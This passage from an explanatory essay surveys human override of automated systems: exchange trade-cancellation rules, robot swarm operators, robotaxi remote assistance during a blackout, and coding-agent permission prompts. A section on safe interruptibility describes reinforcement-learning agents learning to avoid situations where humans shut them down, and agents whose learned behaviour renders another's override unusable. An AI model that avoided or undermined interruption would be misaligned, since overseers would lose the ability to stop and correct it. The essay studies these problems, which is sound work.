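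Knight had argued against this approach two years earlier in a letter to the SEC, which asked for principles instead of numerical thresholds, especially for rarely traded shares and for news that changes what a company is worth. Under broader principles, Knight could at least have argued for relief.

Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, defended the outcome within days. In a statement that the law firm CMS published as *SEC* (2012), she said that clear rules on which trades exchanges could cancel had given the market certainty. Automatic pauses had also stopped trading in the shares that moved most. Her case is stronger because the firms on the other side had traded in good faith at plausible prices, and many had presumably resold the shares or hedged them. Cancelling the trades would have moved much of the loss from Knight to those firms and given every broker less reason to test its software.

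Knight needed its own way to halt the program, because an exchange's pause is triggered by price moves, and the price of most of these shares didn't move enough. Only Knight could see that its program was sending thousands of orders for each customer order. SEC investigators concluded that the firm had checked whether its existing controls worked but hadn't asked what would happen if the order program itself failed. They also found that, before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error in that program. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and its staff didn't act on them. Knight's successor paid $12 million to settle the charges.

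### Price bands, and the morning of 24 August 2015

From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, which a single stray trade could cause. InvestmentNews' *Stricter rules may be needed for high-frequency traders* reports that Schapiro complained such trades could trigger needless halts. She favoured blocking the stray trade and letting the others continue.

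The result was "limit up-limit down", which the SEC approved in May 2012 and explains in *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. Exchanges may not execute a trade outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others, with wider limits for very cheap shares. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. In effect, a fixed rule reviews every trade before it takes effect, with no noticeable delay. Because the bands block trades before they happen, they also address the market makers' worry that a cancellation could leave them with a hedge for a trade that no longer exists.

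The price bands had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, after a slump in China. SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that the main S&P 500 future had fallen to its limit of 5% below Friday's close before share trading opened in New York. The price bands then triggered 1,278 trading halts that day. More than 80% of these were in exchange-traded products, according to an SEC official quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, while Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* gives an estimate of 85%. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that 327 products were halted, so each was halted about three times on average.

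Critics blamed the safeguards for part of the disorder. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half of the shares that the funds held did not start trading on the New York Stock Exchange at the opening that morning, because the exchange had its own protections against a rush of selling. Without current prices for the holdings, traders couldn't tell what a fund was worth or hedge a purchase of it, so they stayed away. The funds' prices fell and hit the bands, and the resulting halts made hedging even harder. Each safeguard applied to a single security, but traders could have steadied prices only if several securities had been trading at once.

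This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index also swung violently, although all the Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. Frightened sellers and scarce buyers would have caused trouble under any rule. A survey of fund providers, market makers and exchange officials found a consensus that the bands needed to change, but no consensus on how to change them.

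The 2015 halts still compare somewhat favourably with 2010, when traders had to wait until the evening to learn which trades the exchanges would cancel. In 2015 traders knew the rule in advance, even if they disliked its effects. Because the rule was written down, regulators could trace those effects to particular provisions. The exchanges later revised their procedure so that a halted share resumes trading first on the exchange where it is listed.

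### When the rule itself goes wrong

The best reply to the commitment argument is that nobody can write a rule for a situation that nobody has imagined. A price band slows a 30% fall caused by real news just as it slows one caused by an error. In 2010 BATS insisted on keeping some freedom to choose the reference price, because the last sale is sometimes itself a bad trade. The SEC agreed, and for the largest events it also let exchanges choose the period under review. BlackRock, another large asset manager, objected that a fixed percentage is of little use if the exchange can still choose the price it is measured from. That is true in principle, but by BATS's account choosing the percentage held up the decision on 6 May, so the new rules did address the cause of the delay.

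A rule can also fail because its inputs are wrong. On 3 June 2024 a fault in the shared system that calculates price bands halted trading in dozens of shares on the New York Stock Exchange. The fault was apparently connected with a software update. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive class of shares, worth more than $600,000 each, appeared to trade at about $185. The exchange cancelled those trades the same day. Letting them stand for the sake of predictability would have been unreasonable, and the rules allowed for failures of the market's own systems.

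But the incident also shows that people can badly misjudge what an exchange will do. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage, reported that some of its customers had seen the low price and sent orders to buy at whatever price was available when trading resumed. The exchange filled some of these orders at more than $700,000 a share and refused to cancel the trades. The brokerage said it lost about $48 million.

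Discretion is therefore easiest to defend when the market's own systems have failed, since a rule that runs on false inputs protects nobody. It is hardest to defend when those systems have worked and the only question is which trader should bear a loss, as with Knight. In both situations traders can see which trades the exchange has cancelled and complain, which they could not do if a mechanism's operator could secretly alter its results.

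## Robot swarms and the operator who steps in

A robot swarm is a large group of simple, cheap robots that sense only their immediate surroundings and exchange messages only with robots nearby. Engineers build swarms this way so that the group keeps working when some robots break down, get lost or drop out of radio contact. But a human operator who wants to change the group's decision has little idea what most of the robots have seen, and may not be able to reach them all. The builder also usually has no full record of what the robots did, whereas a stock exchange records every order, so its staff can reconstruct what the trading programs did.

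### How a swarm chooses a site

Roboticists often test swarms on the "best-of-n" problem, in which the group must find and agree on the best of several options. In *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) simulated a version based on honeybees looking for a new nest. A hundred robots leave a central hub in random directions. A robot that finds a possible site flies back and advertises it to the others with a "dance" that lasts longer for better sites. It then inspects the site and dances again, repeating this cycle more often for better sites. Robots with nothing to advertise wander around the hub until they meet a dancer, then inspect that dancer's site. When a robot counts enough others at its site, it flies back to the hub and signals that it is time to move. The robots leave once all those around them are giving the same signal.

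Suppose equal numbers of robots first find site A, with a quality of 0.9, and site B, with a quality of 0.6. A's robots dance 1.5 times as long as B's, so they attract 60% of the next recruits. In the following rounds, A's share rises to 69%, 77% and 84%. No robot needs to have visited both sites or to have a count of the robots supporting each.

Other swarms use different rules for updating a robot's opinion. Under one rule, a robot that receives a conflicting opinion adopts it at once. Under another, called cross-inhibition, the robot first becomes undecided and adopts an opinion later. According to *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025), both rules can lead the swarm to the best option even when only a slight majority of robots senses the environment correctly.

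The bee-like method can fail when a mediocre site is easier to find. If the mediocre site, B, lies near the hub and 80% of the first scouts find it, support for the better site, A, grows from 20% to 27%, 36%, 46% and 56% over four rounds, so A takes the lead only in the fourth. If enough robots gather at B before then, the swarm settles there. The simulations fit this pattern. In eight of ten landscapes, between 58% and 99.5% of the robots committed to the best site, and most of the others fell into traps. In the remaining two, an adequate site lay near the hub and the best one lay further away, near traps and obstacles, and only 9% and 3% of the robots committed to the best site.

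### What the operator can see

The robots in these simulations have no satellite positioning and only short-range radio. Once a robot leaves the hub, nobody knows where it is. The operator's display can show how many robots left in each direction and what the returning ones reported. Crandall and colleagues also suggest drawing conclusions from robots' failure to return. For example, if robots that leave towards the north-east repeatedly don't come back, something dangerous is probably there.

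If every robot instead reported everything it sensed to the operator, the robots would need the long-range radios that the design leaves out to keep them cheap. The operator would also receive more messages than a person can read, and a swarm that waited for instructions based on those reports would stop working whenever the link failed.

In *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems*, Kelly, Soorati and colleagues (2024) measured the volume of messages in a simulation where 25 robots patrolled a square 100 metres on each side, looking for events that needed their attention. In the decentralised version, each robot searched at random and reported any event it was watching. In the hierarchical version, a robot that saw several events at once stopped and became a leader. Other robots joined it, and it combined their observations into one message. In a hybrid version, the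 robots worked alone until one saw a larger cluster of events.

| | Median wait before a robot reached an event | Messages to the operator per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 42 seconds | 9.9 |
| Hierarchical | 34 seconds | 4.5 |
| Hybrid (three events needed to form a group) | 26 seconds | 3.9 |

The hybrid did best because it delayed the choice of leaders. Under the hierarchical rule, robots formed groups early, often in places where few events later occurred, and the groups were slow to move. Leaders also shortened waits by sending robots to busier places. When the researchers removed this ability, the median wait rose to about 46 seconds, no better than with no leaders.

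This is good evidence that a swarm can report less and still perform better, but weaker evidence that an operator would understand the swarm, because the experiment had no human operators and four messages a second is still too many to read. The leaders also have to exchange more messages with their followers, which requires reliable links inside the swarm. And a summary short enough to read leaves out the individual observations an operator would need to check a particular decision.

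### Why stepping in early can make things worse

Even an operator with a perfect link to the swarm can do harm by intervening too soon. In the example with the nearby site, an operator who stopped the swarm after three rounds and imposed the site with the most support would choose B, although A was about to overtake it. Researchers use the term "neglect benevolence" for situations in which a swarm does better if the operator waits before giving a new instruction.

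In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 people each guide 40 simulated robots around a field to look for 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it together. The operator could broadcast a direction of travel, but each robot misjudged that direction by a random amount. The robots then corrected these errors by repeatedly averaging their headings with their neighbours'.

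This averaging takes time, and it works better in a large group. If the errors are independent and 40 robots average all of them equally, the group's heading is off by about a sixth of a typical robot's error. If the swarm has split into four groups of ten, each group is off by nearly a third, and the groups head in different directions. Each new instruction adds new errors, so if the operator keeps changing the heading, the robots never finish correcting the earlier ones.

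All 21 participants worked under three conditions. In one, there was no delay. In another, the commands and the picture on the screen each arrived ten seconds late. The third had the same delays, but the screen also showed where the robots were predicted to be when a command took effect.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Direction commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
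| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity here is a measure from graph theory that is zero when the swarm has split and rises as the robots form more links. The delay made people wait to see the effect of one command before giving the next, and their swarms held together better. But they also found fewer targets, presumably because they were relying on an outdated view of the swarm. With the prediction on screen, they found almost as many targets as without any delay, while giving about a third fewer commands. The experiment therefore shows that people can intervene much less often with little loss in performance, and that waiting keeps a swarm together, but not that waiting improves the final result.

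*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems, which means that the best moment for an instruction can come later than the first opportunity. It also gave an algorithm that calculates this moment, since people have a limited ability to estimate it. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reported that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and that they do better with a display that shows the robots' progress towards agreement.

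Neglect benevolence applies to instructions that redirect a swarm, and it assumes that little harm occurs during the wait, so it doesn't justify waiting when the robots are about to drive off a cliff. An operator who wants to halt the robots doesn't need them to reach agreement first.

### How much influence to give the operator

Crandall and colleagues argue that an operator with full authority would be a single point of failure in a system designed to avoid one. They still want an operator, because a person can bring in outside information, adjust the swarm to a landscape its designers did not expect and keep it working towards the aims of the mission. They propose "shared control", in which the robots treat human input as one more piece of information.

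Suppose the operator learns that the area around the hub will soon become dangerous, and the robots cannot sense this. The operator places a virtual beacon in a safer area, and exploring robots tend to fly towards it. If the beacon is too weak, the swarm may choose an excellent site inside the danger zone. If it is too strong, the robots search only around the beacon and miss a much better site that is also safe. The designers therefore let each robot ignore a beacon with some probability, make beacons expire, and impose a waiting time before the operator can place another. These limits mean that an operator who falls asleep cannot leave the swarm stuck, and that one who wants to do harm has to keep intervening.

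This was only a preliminary design, but members of the same group tested beacons in a 2019 experiment. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall first simulated an operator who stubbornly promoted one site. Strong beacons, which also sent out robots waiting at the hub, could move the swarm to any site, however bad. With weak beacons, the swarm more often chose the best site despite the operator. When the researchers put hidden traps around the best site and had the operator promote it, the swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with weak beacons and at least 80% with strong ones.

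They then recruited 36 people to guide a swarm of 100 robots in three landscapes each, for up to 16 minutes at a time. All the operators used strong beacons. A third could place eight at once and a third only one. The rest had one beacon and a software limiter, which let no more than five robots leave towards the beacon until others came back from that direction. The researchers also varied the operator's map, which was either accurate, missing some sites including the best one, or wrong about the quality of most sites. With no operator, the swarm chose the best site in 34% of 300 runs.

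| | Accurate map | Best site missing | Wrong qualities | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 69% |
| One beacon | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 61% |
| One beacon and limiter | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 50% |

People improved the swarm's choices in all three groups. The overall differences between the groups could be due to chance, but the effect of having more beacons clearly depended on the map's accuracy. People with eight beacons and a bad map sent robots in several directions and found the map's mistakes. Those with eight beacons and an accurate map had no mistakes to find, and in four of their six failures the swarm never settled on a choice. The researchers observed that constant use of beacons can keep a swarm from reaching agreement, which is another example of neglect benevolence.

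When the researchers tested the limiter with two programmed operators, it raised the success rate from about 34% to 52% for the stubborn one and from at most 46% to 63% for the one that responded to the robots' reports. With real people, it produced the worst results of the three arrangements. One reason was that a swarm can split evenly between two similar sites, and the limiter left people too little influence to break the tie. Designers have reason to be cautious about such a rule because it restrains good operators as well as bad ones, and the programmed operators were poor predictors of how good real operators would be.

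The experiment also favoured override because the researchers had chosen landscapes in which the swarm does badly. With the swarm at 34% accuracy, an operator who corrected half of its wrong choices could spoil almost all of its right ones without doing net harm. In another of their simulations, the swarm alone chose the best site 95% of the time when no poorer sites stood in the way. Even an operator who corrected every mistake in that case would do net harm if they spoiled more than one in 19 of the good choices.

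More recent studies look at ways to influence a swarm without commanding each robot. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) distinguishes direct influence, such as taking control of a leader, from indirect influence, such as changing how far apart the robots stay. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), 31 people used both kinds on a tablet, tapping areas of the map that the robots should avoid and swiping near trapped robots to push them free. The push also moved every other robot within its radius. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) limits the human further, to steering a single robot among autonomous ones. That person can tell the other robots where the target is only after their own robot has found it or received its location from a neighbour, so they have no more authority than any other member of the swarm.

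Some groups accept no commands. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) had 24 people use a sheepdog-like robot to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen in virtual reality. When people steered the robot with a joystick, they penned 10 animals on average in 90 seconds. When they gave it commands such as "drive" or "flank left" and its software worked out the path, they penned 20 and reported a lower workload. For "drive", the software keeps the robot just outside a boundary it draws around the flock, on the side opposite the pen.

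Even so, ten of the 24 preferred the joystick, and 14 said their ideal system would combine both methods. Several of their suggestions concerned cases that the commands handled badly, such as a flock that had split. The operator also has little control over such a group, since the "stop" command stops the helper but not the animals. An operator can't make a flock of birds near a runway stop moving, and can at best stop disturbing it.

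### When agents learn from being interrupted

The robots in the bee experiments follow fixed rules, so an operator's intervention affects only the decision at hand. Agents that learn from experience may behave differently long after an intervention. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to prefer the actions that earn the most. If a human interruption lowers the reward, the agent may learn to avoid the situations in which humans interrupt it.

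*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside, which is the more important job. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The human means only to protect the robot from the rain, but the average reward for going out drops to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

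Roughly speaking, an agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as well as it would have if nobody had ever interrupted it. To achieve this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour and not as an event in its environment. Whether this works depends on how the agent updates its estimates. After taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′, it compares its old estimate of the action's value with

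reward + γ × (value of the next action in s′)

where γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. A method called Q-learning inserts the best action available in s′. Another method, Sarsa, inserts the action that the agent really takes next, even if a human forced it. With Sarsa, half of the robot's trips outside count as trips that lead to a shutdown. With Q-learning, they count as trips after which it could have carried a box. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible under suitable conditions, and Sarsa needs a small change.

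Because of one of these conditions, the proof requires that the stop button sometimes has no effect while the agent is learning. An agent that humans always stop at the same point would never find out what lies beyond it. The button must still become fully reliable in the limit. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance of failure after t steps is proportional to 1/log t, so it only halves between the thousandth step and the millionth. Such a slow decline may be acceptable in a simulation but not for a robot working near a cliff.

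#### Learning from another agent's interruption

An agent in a group can also learn the wrong lesson from interruptions to another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn rewards for speed and lose some for following too closely. Adam sometimes takes control and brakes, but not when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Bob never intervenes.

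Suppose, using invented numbers, that Bob's car earns 10 points a minute at full speed and 4 when Adam brakes in front of it, and loses 2 for driving too close. If Adam never brakes, keeping a safe distance earns 10 and following closely earns 8, so Bob's car keeps its distance. Now suppose Adam brakes only when Bob's car is at a safe distance, and does so half the time. Keeping that distance then earns 7 on average and following closely still earns 8, so Bob's car learns to follow closely. When it snows and Adam needs to brake, he doesn't dare with Bob's car so close behind. His car has obeyed every command and his brake still works, but the other car's behaviour has made his override unusable. A malicious Adam could also brake selectively to teach Bob's car something dangerous.

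It would not be enough to give each car an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own. The older definition also breaks down, because it compares an agent with the best possible policy, and in a group the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define safety by what happens at each step of learning. Let θ be the probability that an agent obeys an attempted interruption. The agents must still be able to try every action in every situation again and again, and each update must satisfy

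P(new estimate | old estimates, situation, action, θ) = P(new estimate | old estimates, situation, action)

Under this definition, interruptions must not change what an agent learns from a given action in a given situation. They may still make some situations more common than others. So if the group could settle into several stable patterns, interruptions can push it towards one of them even when the definition is met.

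Agents that observe everybody's actions can meet this standard. Bob's car would keep one score for "I keep my distance and Adam's car drives on" and another for "I keep my distance and Adam's car brakes". Adam's interruptions change how often each combination occurs, but the first score stays at 10 and the second at 4. The researchers prove that any group of such agents meets the standard if it explores enough and uses an update rule like Q-learning's.

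This result covers the scores but only partly covers the choices that agents base on them. Bob's car still has to predict whether Adam's car will brake. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that if it predicts this from past behaviour, the interruptions still influence it. The number of scores also grows very fast with the number of agents. Ten cars with five possible actions each have almost ten million combinations of actions in every situation.

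For this reason, many systems use independent learners, which record only their own actions. The same guarantee fails for them. The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point only if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1, and with probability ε picks an action at random to explore. When the first agent plays 0, it earns a point with probability

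(ε/2)(1 − θ)

since the second agent must be free of interruption, explore and happen to pick 0. With ε at 0.2, the chance is 10% without interruptions and 1% when θ is 0.9. The first agent cannot see why its reward has fallen, so it blames its own action.

The proposed remedy is to signal to every agent, after each step, whether any agent was interrupted. If one was, all of them discard that step. Bob's car would then learn only from the steps in which Adam did not brake. In those steps, keeping a safe distance earns 10 and following closely earns 8, so the car would learn to drop back. Discarding data can also introduce bias. If software deleted every record that ended in a near-collision, a car trained on the remaining records would act as if near-collisions never happened. The proof avoids this bias because, in its model, interruptions depend on the situation and the agents' actions but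 not on the results of those actions.

The remedy is harder to apply to a swarm than to two cars. The signal has to reach every agent, including those out of radio range of the interrupted one. The remedy also wastes data. If humans interrupt each agent in 1% of steps, independently of the others, a group of 100 can use only 37% of its experience, and a group of 1,000 can use less than one step in 20,000. A designer could discard only the steps in which a nearby agent was interrupted, but the proof does not cover that.

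A more basic objection is that Orseau and Armstrong assume the designer has chosen the right rewards, when people often interrupt an agent because its goal was badly specified. If the designer forgot that rain damages the robot, an agent that learns nothing from being carried inside will go out in the rain every time. Safe interruptibility keeps the override usable, but someone still has to correct the reward. The theorems for groups also concern agents that can see the full situation and store their estimates in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks, on which most current systems depend, to future work. Whether an agent that plans ahead has an incentive to accept being switched off is a separate question.

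### Armed swarms and the human veto

The dispute over human control is sharpest for swarms that carry weapons. The Red Cross, many governments and a coalition of campaign groups want humans to supervise such weapons and be able to stop them in time, and some want a person to approve every attack. Such case-by-case review depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam, so the designer has to decide in advance what the robots do when they lose contact. Jamming will stop the attack if they are programmed to abandon it, and will remove the human veto if they are programmed to continue. Manufacturers supplying the war in Ukraine have already fitted drones with software that keeps following a target after jamming has cut the link. Designers can also build limits on area, time and type of target into each robot. These work without a link and can halt an attack, but not in response to a school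 bus entering the permitted area. The swarm experiments suggest that even when the link works, an operator who sees only summaries cannot judge individual targets.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. A group of government experts is drafting elements of a possible agreement and is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General has called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, but its resolutions do not bind states. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The wording matters for override because a requirement of human "control" could oblige designers to keep a working veto, whereas a commander can satisfy "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in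 American military policy, by setting limits before launch, even without being able to recall the swarm afterwards.

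## Robotaxis and coding agents that ask a human about each case

Case-by-case review can fail even when every radio link works, because too many machines may send questions at once. Each Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco decides for itself how to drive, without voting or negotiating with the others, but all the cars send their questions to the same human staff. On the evening of 20 December 2025, a power cut gave hundreds of them the same question. Coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, can also overload a single person. The main danger with them is that the developer answers promptly without reading the request.

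### The evening the traffic lights went out

When a Waymo car can't determine what to do, it sends a question to a remote assistance worker, who studies the scene and replies with advice. The worker doesn't steer or brake, and Waymo says the car can reject the advice. At a junction with dark traffic lights, the car follows the American rule for a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. Sometimes it also asks a worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's public account of the power cut, says these checks date from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

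This time a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. The account below comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses taxi services. One is by Waymo (2026). The other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), also presents the views of the city's police, firefighters and emergency dispatchers.

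| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars cope without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo in the way and have to move it |
| 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stalled Waymo; it arrives 40 minutes late |
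| 5:43 | A dispatcher asks Waymo to remove a car that is blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo notes that ordinary congestion caused some of these stops. Its cars crossed dark signals more than 7,000 times that day, so most crossings cannot have involved a long stop. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo knew of 62 cars that its roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

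The city counted 42 incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that its records undercount such incidents, because staff were dealing with the emergency, and that it can't cleanly separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. Waymo later told a city hearing that the surge in the cars' requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The requests therefore delayed the people who most needed to override the cars, including firefighters who wanted a particular car out of the road and, unlike most overriders, knew exactly what was wrong and what to do about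 it.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The record supports him, since each car stopped, asked and waited as its designers intended, and the trouble came from hundreds doing so at once. Some robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that clearing such a jam can require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats every car as independent.

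The value of the confirmations is harder to judge, because it depends on how often workers stopped a car from making a mistake and how often their answers introduced one. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies it questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose even how often their remote staff step in. It does describe one case in which federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

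### How a queue gets out of hand

Because the real request rates are secret, the cost of waiting is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose sixty reviewers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 120 requests a minute. (The size is realistic: in February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars.)

On a normal day, 100 requests arrive each minute. If they arrive at random, about one in nine has to wait, for three seconds on average, according to the standard formula for telephone queues. If a power cut raises the rate to 150 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach a reviewer. If the rate then falls back to 100, the reviewers reduce the backlog by only 20 requests a minute and need another 30 minutes to clear it, so the 20-minute surge disrupts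 traffic for 50 minutes.

A company that plans for normal days will rarely foresee a surge in requests. If 800 cars each ask about once every eight minutes, independently of one another, they will make about 100 requests a minute, and chance alone will almost never raise that to 150. Like the jury theorem, this calculation depends on independence. A shared cause makes every car ask at the same time, and a larger fleet does not protect against that.

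The example simplifies by assuming an endless supply of cars. A real car can't make another request while it waits, so the queue eventually levels off. With 829 cars that would together make 150 requests a minute if none were waiting, it levels off at about 166 stopped cars, including those whose requests a reviewer is handling. That is far fewer than 600, but the queue stops growing only because a fifth of the fleet is stopped in the road.

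At the March hearing, a city supervisor objected to Waymo's reliance on remote workers in the Philippines. Waymo replied that their location had made no difference during the power cut, and the figures in the senator's report support this. The average signal delay was 250 milliseconds for Waymo's overseas staff and 150 for those in America. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a car is waiting for minutes, though it could matter when a worker is advising a moving car.

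The number of reviewers and the time they spend on each request do matter. Fifteen more reviewers would have kept up with 150 requests a minute, and so would the original sixty if each had spent 24 seconds on a request instead of 30. Working faster costs nothing and nobody has to authorise it, so overworked reviewers are likely to do that.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars enough context to ask fewer questions at traffic lights that are out. An internal alert now goes off when these questions surge, so that managers can react faster than they did in December, when they suspended the service almost an hour after the surge. Waymo also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

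Managers can use the alert to halt the whole fleet without judging any single case, which is also why halts are useful on a stock exchange. But suspending rides doesn't remove cars from the streets. Reports to the city peaked after 5:55 p.m., when cars still had to find somewhere to park or return to a depot.

At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Waymo disclosed the figures three weeks later but still claimed confidentiality for other data. It also told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address. San Francisco replied that it still didn't know where the cars had stopped or for how long. It asked for mandatory emergency plans scaled to fleet size, and for joint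 exercises to test them.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, adopted new rules on 28 April. Their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can send an electronic message ordering driverless cars out of an area, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A 2024 state law had already called for the 30-second answer, so the rules are only partly a response to the power cut.

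The electronic order is probably the more important of the two provisions, because it can reach every car in an area without anyone at Waymo answering a call. A hotline, however fast, handles one car at a time, and its staff can again receive too many calls. In December the fire department sent "avoid the area" messages, but a Waymo still blocked a unit on its way to the fire. In March the company would not commit to connecting such messages directly to its cars.

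Three days after the provisions took effect, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in a parking area at San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked the state to make companies prove, before deployment, that their cars can handle extraordinary conditions. The firefighters' union described cars travelling in a line, where all of them get stuck if the front car cannot handle a situation.

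In May the CPUC questioned Waymo about its handling of emergencies, and they agreed to extend the review of Waymo's expansion application until 25 September, according to Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026). In August a bill to set emergency standards for remote operators was awaiting a vote in the State Assembly, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin's (2026) report for the association of Californian cities. Within days of the power cut, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, had called for regulation of remote operations in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

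### Whether reviewers still read what they approve

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and install software on a developer's computer. Many such agents pause before a risky step and ask for permission. Unlike a stopped robotaxi, a paused coding agent rarely holds up other people, so a queue of requests does little harm. But developers who get dozens of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, learn to click "approve" without checking.

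Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of its permission requests. The figure comes from real use, but it doesn't show how carefully people review. Suppose that five requests in every hundred are bad. A careful developer might refuse all five, plus two good ones they would rather do differently. A careless one might miss all five and refuse seven good ones. Both approve 93%. The approval rate depends on both the errors a reviewer catches (r) and the good decisions the reviewer spoils (c), so nobody can work out either from the rate alone. To measure them, a company would have to insert known bad requests among the real ones and count how many users approve, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto baggage scanner screens.

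In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let its coding agent, Claude Code, act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be replacing case-by-case review with watching the work and stopping it when something looks wrong. That may be sensible, or they may just be tired of reviewing each case. The figures don't measure whether users caught the mistakes that mattered.

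Interviews give a closer view. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly. They found four kinds of oversight work:

- setting limits before giving the agent a task;
- working out a plan together with the agent;
- watching it as it works;
- reviewing the result afterwards.

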